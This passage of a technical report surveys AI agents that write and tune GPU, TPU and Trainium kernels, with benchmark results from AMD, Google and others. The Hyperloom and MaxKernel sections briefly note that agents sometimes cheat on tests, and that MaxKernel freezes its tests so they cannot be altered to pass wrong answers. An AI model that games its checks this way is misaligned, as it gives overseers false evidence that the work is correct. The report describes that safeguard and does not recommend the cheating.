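Early in a port, the gains can be much larger. In the example from the previous section, the lab replaced its attention kernel with a plain version that was five times slower, and each step took 1.8 times as long. Attention then took 1.0 of that 1.8, or 56% of the step. If an agent writes a kernel five times as fast as the plain version, the whole step becomes 1.8 times as fast. Attention is then back to 20% of the step, so doubling its speed again makes the step only 1.11 times as fast, as calculated above. Because each speedup makes further work on the same kernel less valuable, it is worth profiling again.

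Hong and colleagues measured this effect with Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, running on Trainium with AWS's library for serving models. With 32 requests at a time, attention took 27% of the time, the feed-forward layers 34% and the output layer 18%. Autocomp's new kernel for the output layer raised total throughput by 9%, or by 2% with one request at a time. By the formula, a 9% gain from speeding up a layer that took 18% of the time means that the new kernel is almost twice as fast as the old one.

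The other two kernels were no faster than those in AWS's library. At 32 requests, the model ran 5.05 times as fast with Autocomp's feed-forward kernel as with a naive version, but it ran just as fast with AWS's kernel. Autocomp's attention kernel was slower than AWS's. A lab should therefore compare an agent's kernel with the best one already available for the chip, as well as with the agent's starting point.

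The formula also assumes that kernels run one after another. If the chip exchanges data with other chips while a kernel runs, and the exchange takes longer than the kernel, a faster kernel may save no time. A faster kernel can also save more time than the formula predicts, as happened when Reflection replaced the kernel that was delaying its data exchanges. The lab can find such effects only by timing the whole step.

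### How Hyperloom chooses and accepts kernels

AMD's Hyperloom times the whole workload as part of the loop. AMD (2026) introduced it as an open-source system that optimises inference (running a trained model) on AMD GPUs. The user supplies a model and a configuration, and Hyperloom looks for the bottlenecks itself.

In AMD's *Hyperloom*, a tool called Magpie runs the workload and records a trace, and TraceLens uses the trace to calculate how much time each kernel takes. TraceLens also estimates the roofline, the highest speed that the chip's arithmetic rate and memory bandwidth allow. A kernel that already runs close to that limit can't get much faster, however much time it takes. To find improvements, Arbor then explores changes across the whole workload, and GEAK writes and tunes kernels.

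GEAK chooses which kernel to optimize by multiplying each one's share of GPU time by the speedup it could achieve. In an example from AMD's *GEAK v4* (2026), a fivefold speedup of a kernel that takes 2% of the time is worth less than a 1.15-fold speedup of the matrix multiplication that takes most of the time. By Amdahl's law, the first change speeds up the whole workload by 1.6%, and the second by about 8.5% if the multiplication takes 60% of the time.

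The score is only a rough guide, because it overrates large speedups of kernels that take little of the total time. A tenfold speedup of a kernel with a 10% share scores 10 × 0.1 = 1.0 and saves 9% of the total time. A 1.5-fold speedup of a kernel with a 60% share scores lower, at 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, but saves 20%. Using the share of total time saved, *p*(1 − 1/*s*), would rank them correctly.

GEAK tries easier options first, such as different settings or an existing kernel from another library, and writes new code only if those fail to help. When an agent reports a faster kernel, a second agent applies the change to a clean copy and measures it again. GEAK then installs the kernel reversibly in the running model server. After a warm-up, it times the workload with and without the change, and checks that the server used the new kernel and that the outputs still match. GEAK rejects the kernel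 if the whole workload is no faster, even if the kernel was much faster by itself.

In *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, an independent review of AMD's software, Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) confirm that every candidate has to pass this comparison. They think writing a kernel is easier than getting a speed measurement that can be trusted, partly because agents sometimes cheat on the tests.

AMD says Hyperloom reduces the work of optimising a model from weeks to hours, but its description doesn't include a timed comparison with engineers. The release supports only SGLang and vLLM, two frameworks for serving models. A lab could use the same design for training, but it would have to build its own test that times a few hundred training steps with and without each new kernel and checks that the loss, the model's prediction error, follows the same course.

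### What the loop needs besides a model

The language model needs documentation, especially for chips with little public code. AWS released NKI only in 2024, so models have seen few examples of it. For the Trainium tests, Hong and colleagues selected the relevant instructions for each kernel by hand and added descriptions and examples from AWS's documentation. For the TPU, Hong automated this work with a tool called Agent Builder. It read four sets of public documentation and produced a 3,300-line reference and 22 TPU-specific optimisation strategies, which it added to 15 general ones. To support a new chip this way, someone must still write the program that compiles, tests and times the kernels.

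Source code can fill gaps in the documentation. Shan and colleagues think AMD is well placed for work with agents because its compiler and most of its kernels are open source.

Readable compiler errors reduce the number of attempts an agent needs. The Trainium compiler describes syntax errors clearly enough for a model to correct many of them on the next attempt. If a compiler reports only that compilation failed, the model has no information about what to fix, and a good plan may be discarded because of a typo.

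An agent can time a kernel to see whether a change helped, and use a profiler for clues about what to try next. For some chips, Autocomp reports how full the on-chip memories are. Larger tiles may help if the memories are half empty, but would probably slow the kernel down if they are full. *SwizzlePerf* (2025) gave its model profiler readings and hardware details so that the model could change the order in which a GPU processes blocks of data. The best results were a 2.1-fold speedup and a 70% improvement in how often the GPU found its data in cache.

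The loop also needs idle chips to test on. Two kernels running on the same chip at once slow each other down and make the timings unreliable. Autocomp therefore compiles many versions in parallel on ordinary processors, but tests and times them one at a time on the Trainium chip. If each trial took 30 seconds on the chip, 720 trials would take six hours, and tuning 20 kernels at that rate would take 120 chip-hours. Testing a whole workload can require several chips per trial.

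Agents also multiply the number of tests that run at once. Shan and colleagues report that an engineer working on inference across several machines used to need a couple of machines for testing. The same engineer can now run dozens of agents, each of which needs GPUs and may start more agents. This is one reason AMD's own developers are short of test chips. A lab that ports its code has to take test chips from its experiments or rent more.

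## Results on AMD GPUs

A port to AMD can reuse more existing code than a port to TPUs or Trainium. Triton kernels compile for AMD GPUs, HIPIFY converts much of the CUDA C++, and a language model trained on CUDA code can interpret most HIP code. The remaining differences, which include more than the 64-thread wavefronts, mainly affect speed.

AMD's MI350X and MI355X each combine eight compute chiplets, each with its own cache. When Hu and colleagues ran a large matrix multiplication in the usual order, only 36% of the data the chip needed was in those caches. Reordering the work to account for the chiplets made the multiplication 19% faster. AMD's matrix instructions also have no common pattern for spreading numbers across threads, so a memory layout that works well for one instruction can slow down another. On NVIDIA chips, every size of matrix instruction repeats the same 16-by-16 pattern,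 so a single layout suits them all.

Triton hides much of this from the programmer, but not all. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper from Meta and AMD, explains that NVIDIA kernels often fetch data four to seven steps ahead, using the bulk-copy unit that AMD chips lack. On the MI350X, kernels run best when they fetch about two steps ahead. A Triton kernel tuned for NVIDIA therefore runs on AMD with settings that don't suit the chip.

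Language models are also trained on far less HIP than CUDA. According to Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *Toward Better HIP Kernel Generation for AMD GPUs* (2026), leading models write fluent CUDA but may call HIP functions that don't exist.

### AgentKernelArena

The broadest test of agents on AMD GPUs is AMD's own benchmark, *AgentKernelArena* (Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026). It gave 196 tasks to three commercial coding agents: Cursor Agent, Claude Code and Codex. Each agent had up to an hour per task on an MI300X and could compile, test and profile its code any number of times. The instructions asked for up to three versions of the kernel.

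When the agent finished, a separate program compiled the result. It checked the outputs only if the code compiled, and measured the speed only if the outputs were right. A kernel earned 20 points for compiling, 100 for correct outputs, and 100 times its speedup, so a wrong kernel could never outscore a correct one.

The table shows the best result for each kind of task. The last column gives the range across all eight combinations of agent and model.

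| Task | Number | Baseline | Best mean speedup | Best geometric mean | Still correct on new shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch to HIP | 24 | PyTorch in eager mode | 6.89× | 4.64× | 60–90% |
| HIP to HIP | 24 | A reference HIP kernel | 6.69× | 3.31× | 94–100% |
| Triton to Triton | 148 | The original Triton kernel | 2.13× | 1.31× | 91–99% |

The geometric means are lower than the arithmetic means because a few kernels sped up far more than the rest. In the best Triton result, three quarters of the kernels ran at most 1.45 times as fast as before. In the best HIP-to-HIP result, a tenth ran at least about 20 times as fast.

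The baselines explain much of the difference between the rows. PyTorch's eager mode writes intermediate results to memory after each operation, so an agent can save a lot of time just by merging operations. A lab that already compiles its model with PyTorch gets some of this benefit without an agent, so it would probably gain less from one.

The HIP-to-HIP speedups warrant more caution than the Triton ones. Younesian and colleagues wrote the HIP reference kernels with a language model's help and then reviewed them by hand, so the agents were improving recent, lightly tuned code. Most of the Triton kernels came from vLLM, whose developers had already tuned many of them.

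In a July 2026 follow-up, Younesian and colleagues added four kernels from rocPRIM, a heavily tuned AMD library. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.6, made these kernels 1.15 times as fast on average. In the same test, its average speedup on 20 HIP-to-HIP tasks was 6.08 times. A lab's speedup will probably be around 1.15 times when AMD already supplies a good kernel, and larger when the lab's own code is newly translated.

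### Kernels that fail on new shapes

The agents could see and test several input shapes for each task. To find out whether the kernels worked more generally, Younesian and colleagues created eight more hidden shapes per task. Some of these were two to four times as large. Others had awkward dimensions, such as 37 or 4,003, or were extremely long and thin. The last column of the table counts only cases that the original code could handle.

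Agents that edited a working kernel usually kept it able to handle different input shapes. Those that wrote HIP from scratch often hard-coded the shapes they could see, for example as fixed buffer sizes or loop limits. Cursor Agent wrote a feed-forward kernel that was 9.6 times as fast as PyTorch but reserved on-chip memory for only 32 rows, so it failed with an error on an input with 64 rows.

An error of this kind does a lab little harm because someone notices it at once. Claude Code's version of a Triton kernel for a recurrent layer failed more dangerously. It passed on all the visible shapes, but on a hidden one its outputs were off by as much as 4.70. In a training run, such a kernel could corrupt the gradients without stopping the program.

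A fixed-size kernel can still be useful for a long training run in which the shapes never change. But researchers often change the model width, sequence length and number of attention heads. They would have to retest the kernel after each change, or ask the agent from the start for a kernel that handles a stated range of shapes.

### Why one attempt gives much lower success rates

A second AMD study paints a much bleaker picture. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AMDKernelVault*, gave models one attempt at each of 200 PyTorch-to-HIP tasks from KernelBench, a standard set of kernel-writing problems:

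| Model | Compiled | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.0% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 50.0% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 83.5% | 34.0% |

In AgentKernelArena, six of the eight combinations of agent and model got at least 97% of the PyTorch-to-HIP tasks right. The gap between these results and GPT-5's has several causes, and the largest is probably feedback. GPT-5 had to deliver a finished kernel without running a compiler, while the agents could read their errors and try again. Claude Code ran into about 35 compilation failures during its 24 PyTorch-to-HIP tasks and repaired nearly all of them before the final check. When Younesian and colleagues gave open-weight models (which anyone can download) only a single attempt, their code consistently failed to compile too.

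Liu and colleagues measured the effect of repeated attempts on a separate set of 184 Triton tasks. With three rounds of feedback, Claude Sonnet 4's share of correct kernels rose from 7.6% to 29.8%, and GPT-5's from 3.8% to 15.2%. GPT-5 also wrote much of the HIP code in their training data. Their software compiled and tested each attempt, returned the errors to the model, and kept only kernels that passed. It collected 62,153 HIP kernels, some from a model that got only 24% right on its first attempt.

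AMDKernelVault also used older models, from 2025, while AgentKernelArena used models that were current in April 2026, including Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. Both sets of models now have successors. Because the tasks differed too, the two studies can't show how much each difference contributed to the gap. AgentKernelArena is the better guide for a lab planning a port, because the lab doesn't have to accept a model's first attempt.

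Starting from existing code also helps. On 100 HIP-to-HIP tasks, GPT-5 got 87% right in one attempt, compared with 24% when it wrote HIP from PyTorch. This is a reason to run HIPIFY on a CUDA kernel first and give the agent the result, even if the agent rewrites most of it. The translated code already contains the indexing, the boundary checks and the connection to PyTorch.

### Training small models to write HIP

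Qwen3-8B has 8 billion parameters, so a lab can run it on its own machines without sending code to another company. Liu and colleagues first trained it on examples of correct kernels, which raised its score to 31.5%. They then raised the score to 34.0% with reinforcement learning, which rewarded kernels for compiling, giving the right outputs and running fast.

The training data excluded the test tasks but was not checked for near-duplicates of them, so part of the gain may come from problems that resemble the test. The trained model was also better at writing correct kernels than fast ones. In the HIP-to-HIP test, its ten best kernels averaged a 1.14-fold speedup, compared with 1.32-fold for GPT-5's ten best.

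The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab ran a similar experiment with the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct. The team generated 500 new PyTorch tasks by varying existing problems, combining operations and writing specifications. Gemini 2.5 Flash then produced a correct HIP kernel for each task within five attempts. After training on these examples, the Qwen model solved 13% of the KernelBench problems that consist of a short sequence of operations. Reinforcement learning on MI350X chips raised this to 60%.

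The trained model succeeded mainly by learning to leave a slow operation, such as a convolution, to PyTorch and merge the faster operations around it into one kernel. This avoided many errors but left the slowest part of the work unchanged. About 60% of the correct kernels for these problems matched PyTorch's speed, and none was much faster.

Whole networks remained difficult. In many of them, the generated code created new random weights instead of using the model's own, so its outputs could never match the original model's. Someone checking only whether the code ran and produced outputs of the right size would miss this mistake.

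### GEAK

GEAK, the AMD agent that does the kernel work inside Hyperloom, has had several versions. The first, described in *GEAK* (2025), wrote Triton kernels for AMD GPUs from short instructions. Version 2 added profiler readings and tried several variants in each round.

GEAK version 3 works on whole code repositories. It finds the files that belong to a kernel, finds or writes tests, and runs several agents in parallel to try different changes. AMD's *GEAK V3* reports geometric mean speedups of 3.02x on 16 HIP kernels and 2.22x on 17 Triton kernels, compared with 2.11x and 1.25x for the simpler general-purpose agent that AMD built GEAK on. The HIP speedup averaged only 1.14x on the four kernels that required changes across a repository, and more than 4x on the others.

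The July follow-up to AgentKernelArena compared GEAK version 3, a specialised agent, with general agents on 44 tasks. GEAK and Claude Code both used Opus 4.6, so differences between their results mostly reflect the software around the model. On HIP-to-HIP tasks, Younesian and colleagues measured an average speedup of 9.04x for GEAK and 6.08x for Claude Code, but the medians were almost identical, at 3.03x and 3.05x. GEAK's higher average comes from a few very large gains. On Triton tasks, GEAK's median was 1.31x and Claude Code's was 1.04x, so GEAK helped more consistently with code that was already reasonably fast.

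For version 4, AMD reports geometric-mean speedups of 2.72 on 16 HIP kernels and 2.21 on 15 Triton kernels. The previous version, 3.2, scored 1.99 and 1.64 in the same test. These numbers are not comparable with the 3.02 and 2.22 above, because AMD measured those on a newer chip.

A more demanding test used the kernels that take the most time when AMD GPUs serve real models. GEAK version 4 made these kernels 1.33 times as fast, compared with 1.09 times for Claude Code on its own. GEAK's speedup rose from 1.30 after an average of 47 minutes of search to 1.51 after 104 minutes. AMD makes the chips, the agent and the tests, so a lab should repeat the comparison on its own kernels before relying on these figures.

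AMD also measured the effect on complete serving workloads, and found increases in throughput from 25% to 108%. The smallest was for Kimi K2.6, a mixture-of-experts model, where GEAK rewrote the kernel that multiplies tokens by their experts' weights. Amdahl's law shows how important that kernel must have been. Even if the new version took no time at all, a 25.4% gain would require the old one to take at least

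$$1 - \frac{1}{1.254} \approx 20\%$$

of the total time. For another model, Qwen3-14B, throughput rose by 96%, so the matrix multiplication that GEAK replaced must have taken at least 49%.

Some of these optimisations would not help with training. For MiniMax-M3, GEAK raised throughput by 42% with two changes to the attention kernels. The first split each block of 128 tokens, which the original code handled as one tile, into smaller tiles that better suited AMD's matrix instructions. The same idea could work in a training kernel. The second replaced the matrix instructions with ordinary vector arithmetic when there is only one query. This happens when a model generates text one token at a time, but not in training, which processes many tokens of a text at once.

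### HipKittens

HipKittens, a C++ library from Hu and colleagues, makes AMD kernels easier to write. AMD's fastest kernels are often in assembly, the text form of the chip's own instructions, which few engineers can write well. With HipKittens, the programmer writes commands that operate on tiles, such as "load this tile" or "multiply these two", and the library chooses a memory layout that suits the AMD instruction.

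The standard schedule in HipKittens puts two groups of threads, called wavefronts, on each part of a processor. One wavefront calculates while the other fetches data, and then they swap roles. The usual NVIDIA technique, which reserves some wavefronts for fetching, does poorly on AMD because they occupy registers (the chip's fastest storage) that the calculating wavefronts need. With four fetching wavefronts and eight calculating ones, a matrix multiplication ran at 893 teraFLOPS on the MI355X. With eight wavefronts that all calculated, it reached 1,610 teraFLOPS, slightly more than the best NVIDIA kernels that Hu and colleagues measured on a B200.

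HipKittens also offers a more detailed schedule, which is faster but takes more code:

| Kernel on MI355X | Standard schedule | Detailed schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit matrix multiplication | 48 lines, 3,222 teraFLOPS | 183 lines, 3,327 teraFLOPS |
| Attention, backward pass | 331 lines, 894 teraFLOPS | 989 lines, 1,091 teraFLOPS |

The line counts cover only each kernel's main loop. For matrix multiplication, the longer version has almost four times as much code and runs 3% faster, so the short version is usually good enough. For the backward pass of attention, the longer version has three times as much code and runs 22% faster, which may be worth the effort in a long training run.

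The detailed attention kernel also needed a workaround for AMD's compiler. When only one wavefront runs on each part of a processor, the hardware splits its registers into two kinds. Matrix instructions can read both, but the compiler allows only one kind as input and adds instructions to copy data across. HipKittens lets the programmer assign the registers directly. This raised the kernel's speed from 909 to 1,091 teraFLOPS on texts of 8,192 tokens, but AMD's assembly version reached 1,169. At 4,096 tokens, the two versions were about equally fast.

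An agent that writes plain HIP faces the same compiler limit and may not overcome it even with many more attempts. Giving the agent a library like HipKittens would remove that obstacle, and the agent would have far less code to get right.

### Backward passes

Most of the agent results concern inference or forward passes. Backward kernels have received much less testing:

| Source | Operations tested | Backward passes |
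|---|---|---|
| Younesian and colleagues | Mostly serving kernels, plus common layers and loss functions | One among the named tasks |
| Liu and colleagues | PyTorch operations and Triton kernels | No separate results |
| Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab | Outputs of single operations, short sequences and whole networks | None reported |
| AMD, GEAK version 4 | Single kernels and model serving | None reported |
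| Hu and colleagues | Matrix multiplication, attention, normalisation | Attention |
| Zhang and colleagues | Training of recommendation models | Attention and embedding lookups |

The loss functions in AgentKernelArena are training operations, but the benchmark compares only their outputs, not their gradients. The only named backward task is for RMS normalisation, which rescales values between layers.

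HipKittens provides direct evidence on language models. Hu and colleagues focused on grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. Its backward pass was very slow in the AMD and PyTorch libraries. The HipKittens version was 1.8 to 2.5 times as fast as the fastest alternative in each setting tested. The researchers also used HipKittens kernels to train a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 110-million-parameter BERT model on 10 billion tokens. Both matched models trained with the PyTorch and AMD kernels at predicting text, which a speed test on random inputs could not have shown.

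The best evidence on how agents handle training code comes from Meta, on models that recommend content rather than write text. Zhang and colleagues first tuned two kinds of attention kernel by hand. On the MI350X, tuning cut the first kernel's forward pass from 1.47 to 0.59 milliseconds and its backward pass from 3.67 to 2.17. A smaller matrix instruction sped up the forward pass but slowed the backward pass. Tuning made the second kernel's forward pass 3.22 times as fast but its backward pass only 1.21 times as fast, because the backward pass had started out faster. An agent therefore has to tune the two passes separately.

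On the MI350X, the second kernel's backward pass ended up 1.80 times as fast as on a B200, averaged over several text lengths. The comparison favours AMD because Meta limits its B200s to 750 watts and runs the MI350X at 1,000 watts.

A correctly translated CUDA kernel can also become very slow in its backward pass alone because of AMD's chiplets. In a backward pass, thousands of threads may add their contributions to the same number in memory. Each addition must be atomic, meaning no other thread can interfere halfway through, and on the MI350X the chiplets have to coordinate every time. Zhang and colleagues found that kernels doing this could run over ten times slower than on a B200 when many threads competed for one address.

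The remedy is to add up the values within each block of threads, then send one total to main memory. With 1,024 threads in a block, this replaces up to 1,024 atomic additions with one. In a kernel that counts invalid table entries, the change cut the time from 9.0 to 2.1 milliseconds when 10% of entries were invalid. If threads write to many different addresses, each thread can instead keep a few recent totals and combine repeated additions before writing them out.

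Zhang and colleagues turned these lessons into written instructions for agents, which now use them on other kernels at Meta. The agents choose settings for the chip, reorder the work among chiplets and replace slow atomic additions. The tuning instructions made both handwritten and compiler-generated kernels 1.6 to 2 times as fast. Meta's agents also fix compilation errors that remain after running HIPIFY and write substitutes for small CUDA libraries that have no AMD version. Much of this success depends on engineers having already found what slows the MI350X down, so agents at a lab without that knowledge may not do as well.

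## Results on TPUs and Trainium

An agent porting a CUDA kernel to an AMD GPU can keep much of the kernel's structure. On TPUs and Trainium, it has to rewrite the kernel from the formula it computes, because these chips have no thread blocks or warps. A TPU core processes a kernel's tiles one after another, and the Pallas programmer decides when each tile moves between main memory and on-chip memory.

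Language models have also seen little code for these chips. *JAXBench* (Tschand, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for TPU kernels, reports that Pallas appears in training data orders of magnitude less often than CUDA or even Triton. Models that write fluent GPU code often call Pallas functions that don't exist or choose tile shapes that the chip can't process. In an earlier benchmark that the paper cites, the best model solved only 8.4–10.5% of the Pallas tasks on its first attempt.

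The agent also has to outperform a good compiler, XLA, which already merges operations, arranges data in memory and schedules the whole program. A port can therefore run at a reasonable speed without any handwritten kernels. *Ragged Paged Attention* (2026) explains that when the model code calls a Pallas kernel, XLA treats it as one custom operation, and a separate compiler backend, Mosaic, translates it. The agent then takes over work that XLA would have done for that part of the model.

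How much an agent can speed up an operation depends largely on memory traffic. A TPU v6e can perform 918 trillion BF16 operations per second and read 1.64 trillion bytes per second from main memory, so it needs about 560 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy. One of the large matrix multiplications in Llama-3.1-70B performs about 3,600 operations per byte if each matrix is moved to or from memory only once. XLA runs it at 79% of the chip's peak rate, which leaves an agent little to improve.

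Attention leaves more room for a custom kernel to improve speed, because plain code writes the whole table of attention scores to main memory and reads it back. A good kernel works through the table in small pieces that stay on the chip. MaxText, a library of model code for TPUs, trains Transformer models with such a kernel by default. The MaxText guide *Optimizing with Pallas kernels* recommends custom kernels for operations that are irregular or limited by memory bandwidth.

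### How much documentation helps on TPUs

JAXBench has 50 workloads written in JAX. Seventeen come from production models such as Llama, DeepSeek-V3 and Mamba-2. The other 33 are short sequences of operations from KernelBench, with sizes large enough for XLA to use at least 60% of the chip's matrix-multiplication capacity. An agent therefore can't get an easy speedup from a tiny operation that leaves most of the chip idle.

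Eight of the production workloads come with expert kernels from Tokamax, a public kernel library. Tschand and colleagues tried 203 combinations of tile sizes to make these kernels as fast as possible.

They then tested four ways of writing Pallas kernels on a TPU v6e. All four used Gemini 3 Flash, a small and relatively cheap model, with up to 144 attempts per workload:

| Method | Workloads solved | Faster than XLA | Geometric-mean speedup over XLA |
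|---|---|---|---|
| Separate attempts without feedback | 13 of 50 | 1 | 1.01× |
| Repeated attempts with feedback | 32 of 50 | 9 | 1.18× |
| The same, with TPU documentation | 48 of 50 | 16 | 1.28× |
| Autocomp | 45 of 50 | 38 | 1.36× |

The averages count a workload as 1.00× if the method found no correct kernel or only slower ones. This is reasonable for a port because the lab can keep XLA's version of any operation the agent fails to improve.

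The documentation consisted of a hardware summary, a reference for the relevant Pallas functions, code examples and a list of rules. Adding it to the prompts raised the share of correct attempts from 5.8% to 37.3%. Feedback alone was a poor substitute because error messages leave out many of the rules, and a model that lacks them can retry many times without identifying the problem. The missing rules include the order in which a TPU processes tiles and the requirement that certain tile dimensions be multiples of 8 and 128.

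Autocomp had the same documentation as the simpler loop and solved three fewer workloads, but it beat XLA on more than twice as many. It used the first half of its search to get a correct kernel and the second half to make it faster. The simpler loop used most of its attempts on debugging and rarely improved much on its first correct kernel.

Tschand and colleagues conclude that documentation matters more than a larger model. For correctness on the full benchmark, the evidence supports them. For speed, their own follow-up test on five workloads points the other way:

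| Speedup over XLA on five workloads | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback only | 1.07× | 2.43× |
| Feedback and documentation | 1.59× | 3.82× |
| Autocomp | 2.35× | 3.79× |

Switching to the larger model without documentation produced a larger speedup than giving documentation to the smaller one. With the larger model, Autocomp's advantage over the simpler loop also disappeared. Five workloads are too few to be conclusive, but a lab using a current frontier model may need less elaborate search software than the main results suggest. It should still supply the documentation, which improved both models' results.

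The expert kernels were harder to match. On those eight workloads, they were on average 2.08 times as fast as XLA's code, compared with 1.60 times for Autocomp with Gemini 3 Flash. Autocomp's kernel was faster than the expert one on grouped matrix multiplication, which mixture-of-experts models use (2.21× compared with 1.62×). It was also clearly faster on sparse attention, though the expert kernel there was tuned for a different sparsity pattern. On FlashAttention, Autocomp reached 2.67× compared with the expert kernel's 3.91×, and it found no correct kernel for two kinds of attention used in serving. XLA's code was faster than both Autocomp's and the experts' on an ordinary large matrix multiplication.

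JAXBench checks only a kernel's outputs, on a single chip. It doesn't test gradients or the exchange of data between chips.

### MaxKernel

*MaxKernel* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's own agent system, which divides the work among several specialised agents. One writes tests from the original JAX code before the search begins. The system freezes these tests so the agents writing the kernel can't change them to make a wrong answer pass. In each round, other agents plan a change, write the Pallas code, repair compilation errors, try different tile sizes and profile the result. The profile feeds into the next plan.

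The agents can look up TPU documentation at any point. Wang and colleagues left handwritten kernels out of the documentation to see whether the system could discover TPU optimisations without copying them.

On JAXBench, a single run of five rounds with Gemini 3.1 Pro typically solved 48 of the 50 workloads. The geometric-mean speedup over XLA ranged from 1.19× to 1.42× across runs, with a median of 1.39×. The fastest kernels for each workload from five such runs solved all 50 workloads, beat XLA on 34 and raised the average speedup to 1.62×.

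Beam search reached a speedup of only 1.48×. It gave each version two rounds before discarding the slower ones, but some of the best changes to a Pallas kernel need more than two rounds before they compile. For a lab with limited time to set up a search, several independent runs are simpler and, on this evidence, better.

On the eight workloads with expert kernels, MaxKernel's best versions averaged 2.69× over XLA, ahead of the experts' 2.43×. (The paper's introduction gives lower averages, 2.32× and 2.02×, with MaxKernel still ahead.) The individual results differ widely:

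| Workload | Expert kernel | MaxKernel, best of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | 2.47× | 2.37× |
| Grouped-query attention | 2.40× | 2.51× |
| Multi-head latent attention | 4.26× | 3.87× |
| Sparse attention | 2.45× | 5.03× |
| Paged attention | 2.41× | 6.74× |
| Ragged paged attention | 4.65× | 1.42× |
| Matrix multiplication | 1.03× | 1.03× |
| Grouped matrix multiplication | 1.69× | 2.39× |

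MaxKernel's biggest win and biggest loss are both on the two paged kernels, which are for serving models. Without them, MaxKernel averages 2.57× and the experts average 2.18×. Most of the remaining lead comes from sparse attention and grouped matrix multiplication. MaxKernel and the experts are close on the three common forms of dense attention.

These figures aren't directly comparable with Autocomp's 1.60×. Autocomp used a smaller model in that test, and the two papers' baselines differ. XLA's FlashAttention took 25.2 milliseconds in one paper and 15.4 milliseconds in the other, on the same type of chip.

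Google's announcement, *MaxKernel*, also reports a comparison with a human-written kernel for multi-head latent attention, the form of attention that DeepSeek's models use. In an inference workload on a TPU v5p, MaxKernel reduced the time from 3.12 to 2.856 milliseconds, or 8.7%. In the JAXBench test of the same kind of attention, on a newer chip, the expert kernel was about 10% faster. Together, the two results suggest rough parity between AI-written and expert kernels for this kind of attention.

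The most relevant result for training is for Gated DeltaNet, a layer that replaces ordinary attention in the Qwen3-Next model. MaxKernel wrote kernels for its forward and backward passes. These cut the forward pass from 17.09 to 10.47 milliseconds and the two passes together from 84.51 to 17.99 milliseconds, a speedup of 4.70. Subtracting the forward times gives a drop from about 67.4 to 7.5 milliseconds for the backward pass, making it roughly nine times as fast. The baseline was plain JAX code, and an expert might have achieved much of the same gain, but a lab porting an unusual layer often has nothing better to start from.

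MaxKernel includes an agent that converts code written only for GPUs, in CUDA, Triton or PyTorch, into JAX. The agent removes the GPU-specific optimisations and keeps the calculation, which gives the other agents a simple reference version. An engineer can also run MaxKernel one step at a time and correct the plan or the code before the next agent starts. Google recommends this mode for complex kernels, where an early mistake in the plan can waste many rounds.

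### Tile sizes, fusion and compiler flags

An agent can sometimes speed up a port without writing a new kernel, by changing how the compiler or an existing kernel divides up the work.

Tile size is the most common thing to tune. Suppose a kernel multiplies large BF16 matrices in square tiles of side *b*, and keeps the running totals on the chip. At each step it loads two tiles, which take 4*b*² bytes, and performs 2*b*³ operations. That gives

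$$\frac{2b^3}{4b^2} = \frac{b}{2}$$

operations per byte. With tiles of side 256, the kernel performs 128 operations per byte, far below the 560 that a TPU v6e needs, so the arithmetic units wait for data. Tiles of about 1,120 would be large enough. But larger tiles also take up more on-chip memory, which the kernel needs for fetching the next tiles in advance, and they may not divide the matrix evenly. The best size depends on the matrix shapes and the chip. In the preparation of JAXBench, choosing better tile sizes made the expert kernel for grouped matrix multiplication up to 2.79 times as fast as it was with the default settings.

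XLA also chooses which operations to merge into one kernel (fusion). It can fail to merge operations that would run faster together, or merge so many that too little memory remains for large tiles. An agent can rearrange the JAX code so that XLA groups the operations differently, or write the merged kernel in Pallas.

Compiler flags change such decisions for the whole program. They control, for example, how much on-chip memory a kernel may use and whether the chip exchanges data with other chips while it calculates. An agent can try a flag with almost no coding, but a setting that helps one kernel can slow down another. The agent has to time complete training steps to check for this, which takes more chip time than testing one kernel.

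The best-known result of this kind is from Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), an agent that improves programs by repeatedly changing and scoring them. A person supplies a starting program, instructions and an evaluator program that tests and scores each new version. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve picks earlier versions from a database, has language models modify them, and adds only the best correct versions back. The agent also keeps some variety in the database so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early.

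Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to speed up a matrix-multiplication kernel used to train Gemini. The agent searched for a better rule for choosing tile sizes from the shapes of the matrices. It did not change the kernel's arithmetic, which limited the risk of wrong results. The team collected real matrix shapes from the kernel's users, ran the search on half of the shapes and tested the rule on the rest. The kernel ran 23% faster on average with the new rule than with the one Google's experts had written, which reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%.

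The saving was small because the kernel accounted for only a small part of training. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes about 19% less time. By Amdahl's law, a 1% saving then implies that the kernel originally took

$$\frac{0.01}{1 - 1/1.23} \approx 5\%$$

of the training time, or more if waiting for data from other chips cancelled out some of the speedup.

A 1% cut in training time was still worthwhile for Google. It frees the whole cluster for a day on a 100-day run, and finding it took days of automated experiments instead of weeks or more of engineers' work. A small lab that has just ported its code should look for larger savings first.

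Code that has had less tuning can improve far more. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the system's first year, reports that the payments company Klarna used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest Transformer models, but it doesn't name the chips. The review also reports that AlphaEvolve's suggestions led to compiler optimisation strategies that cut the storage space of software by nearly 9%, though this doesn't show that the agent made compiled TPU programs faster. Google engineer Laurynas Tamulevičius has announced AlphaEvolve's general release on Google Cloud, so labs outside Google can now try such searches on their own code.

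### AccelOpt on Trainium

The most detailed evidence on tuning for Trainium comes from *AccelOpt*, a system built by researchers at Stanford, AWS and the University of Toronto. It uses three agents. The planner reads a kernel and its profile and proposes one change. The executor writes the code, making two attempts at each plan. The summariser writes short lessons from selected results for the planner to use in the next round.

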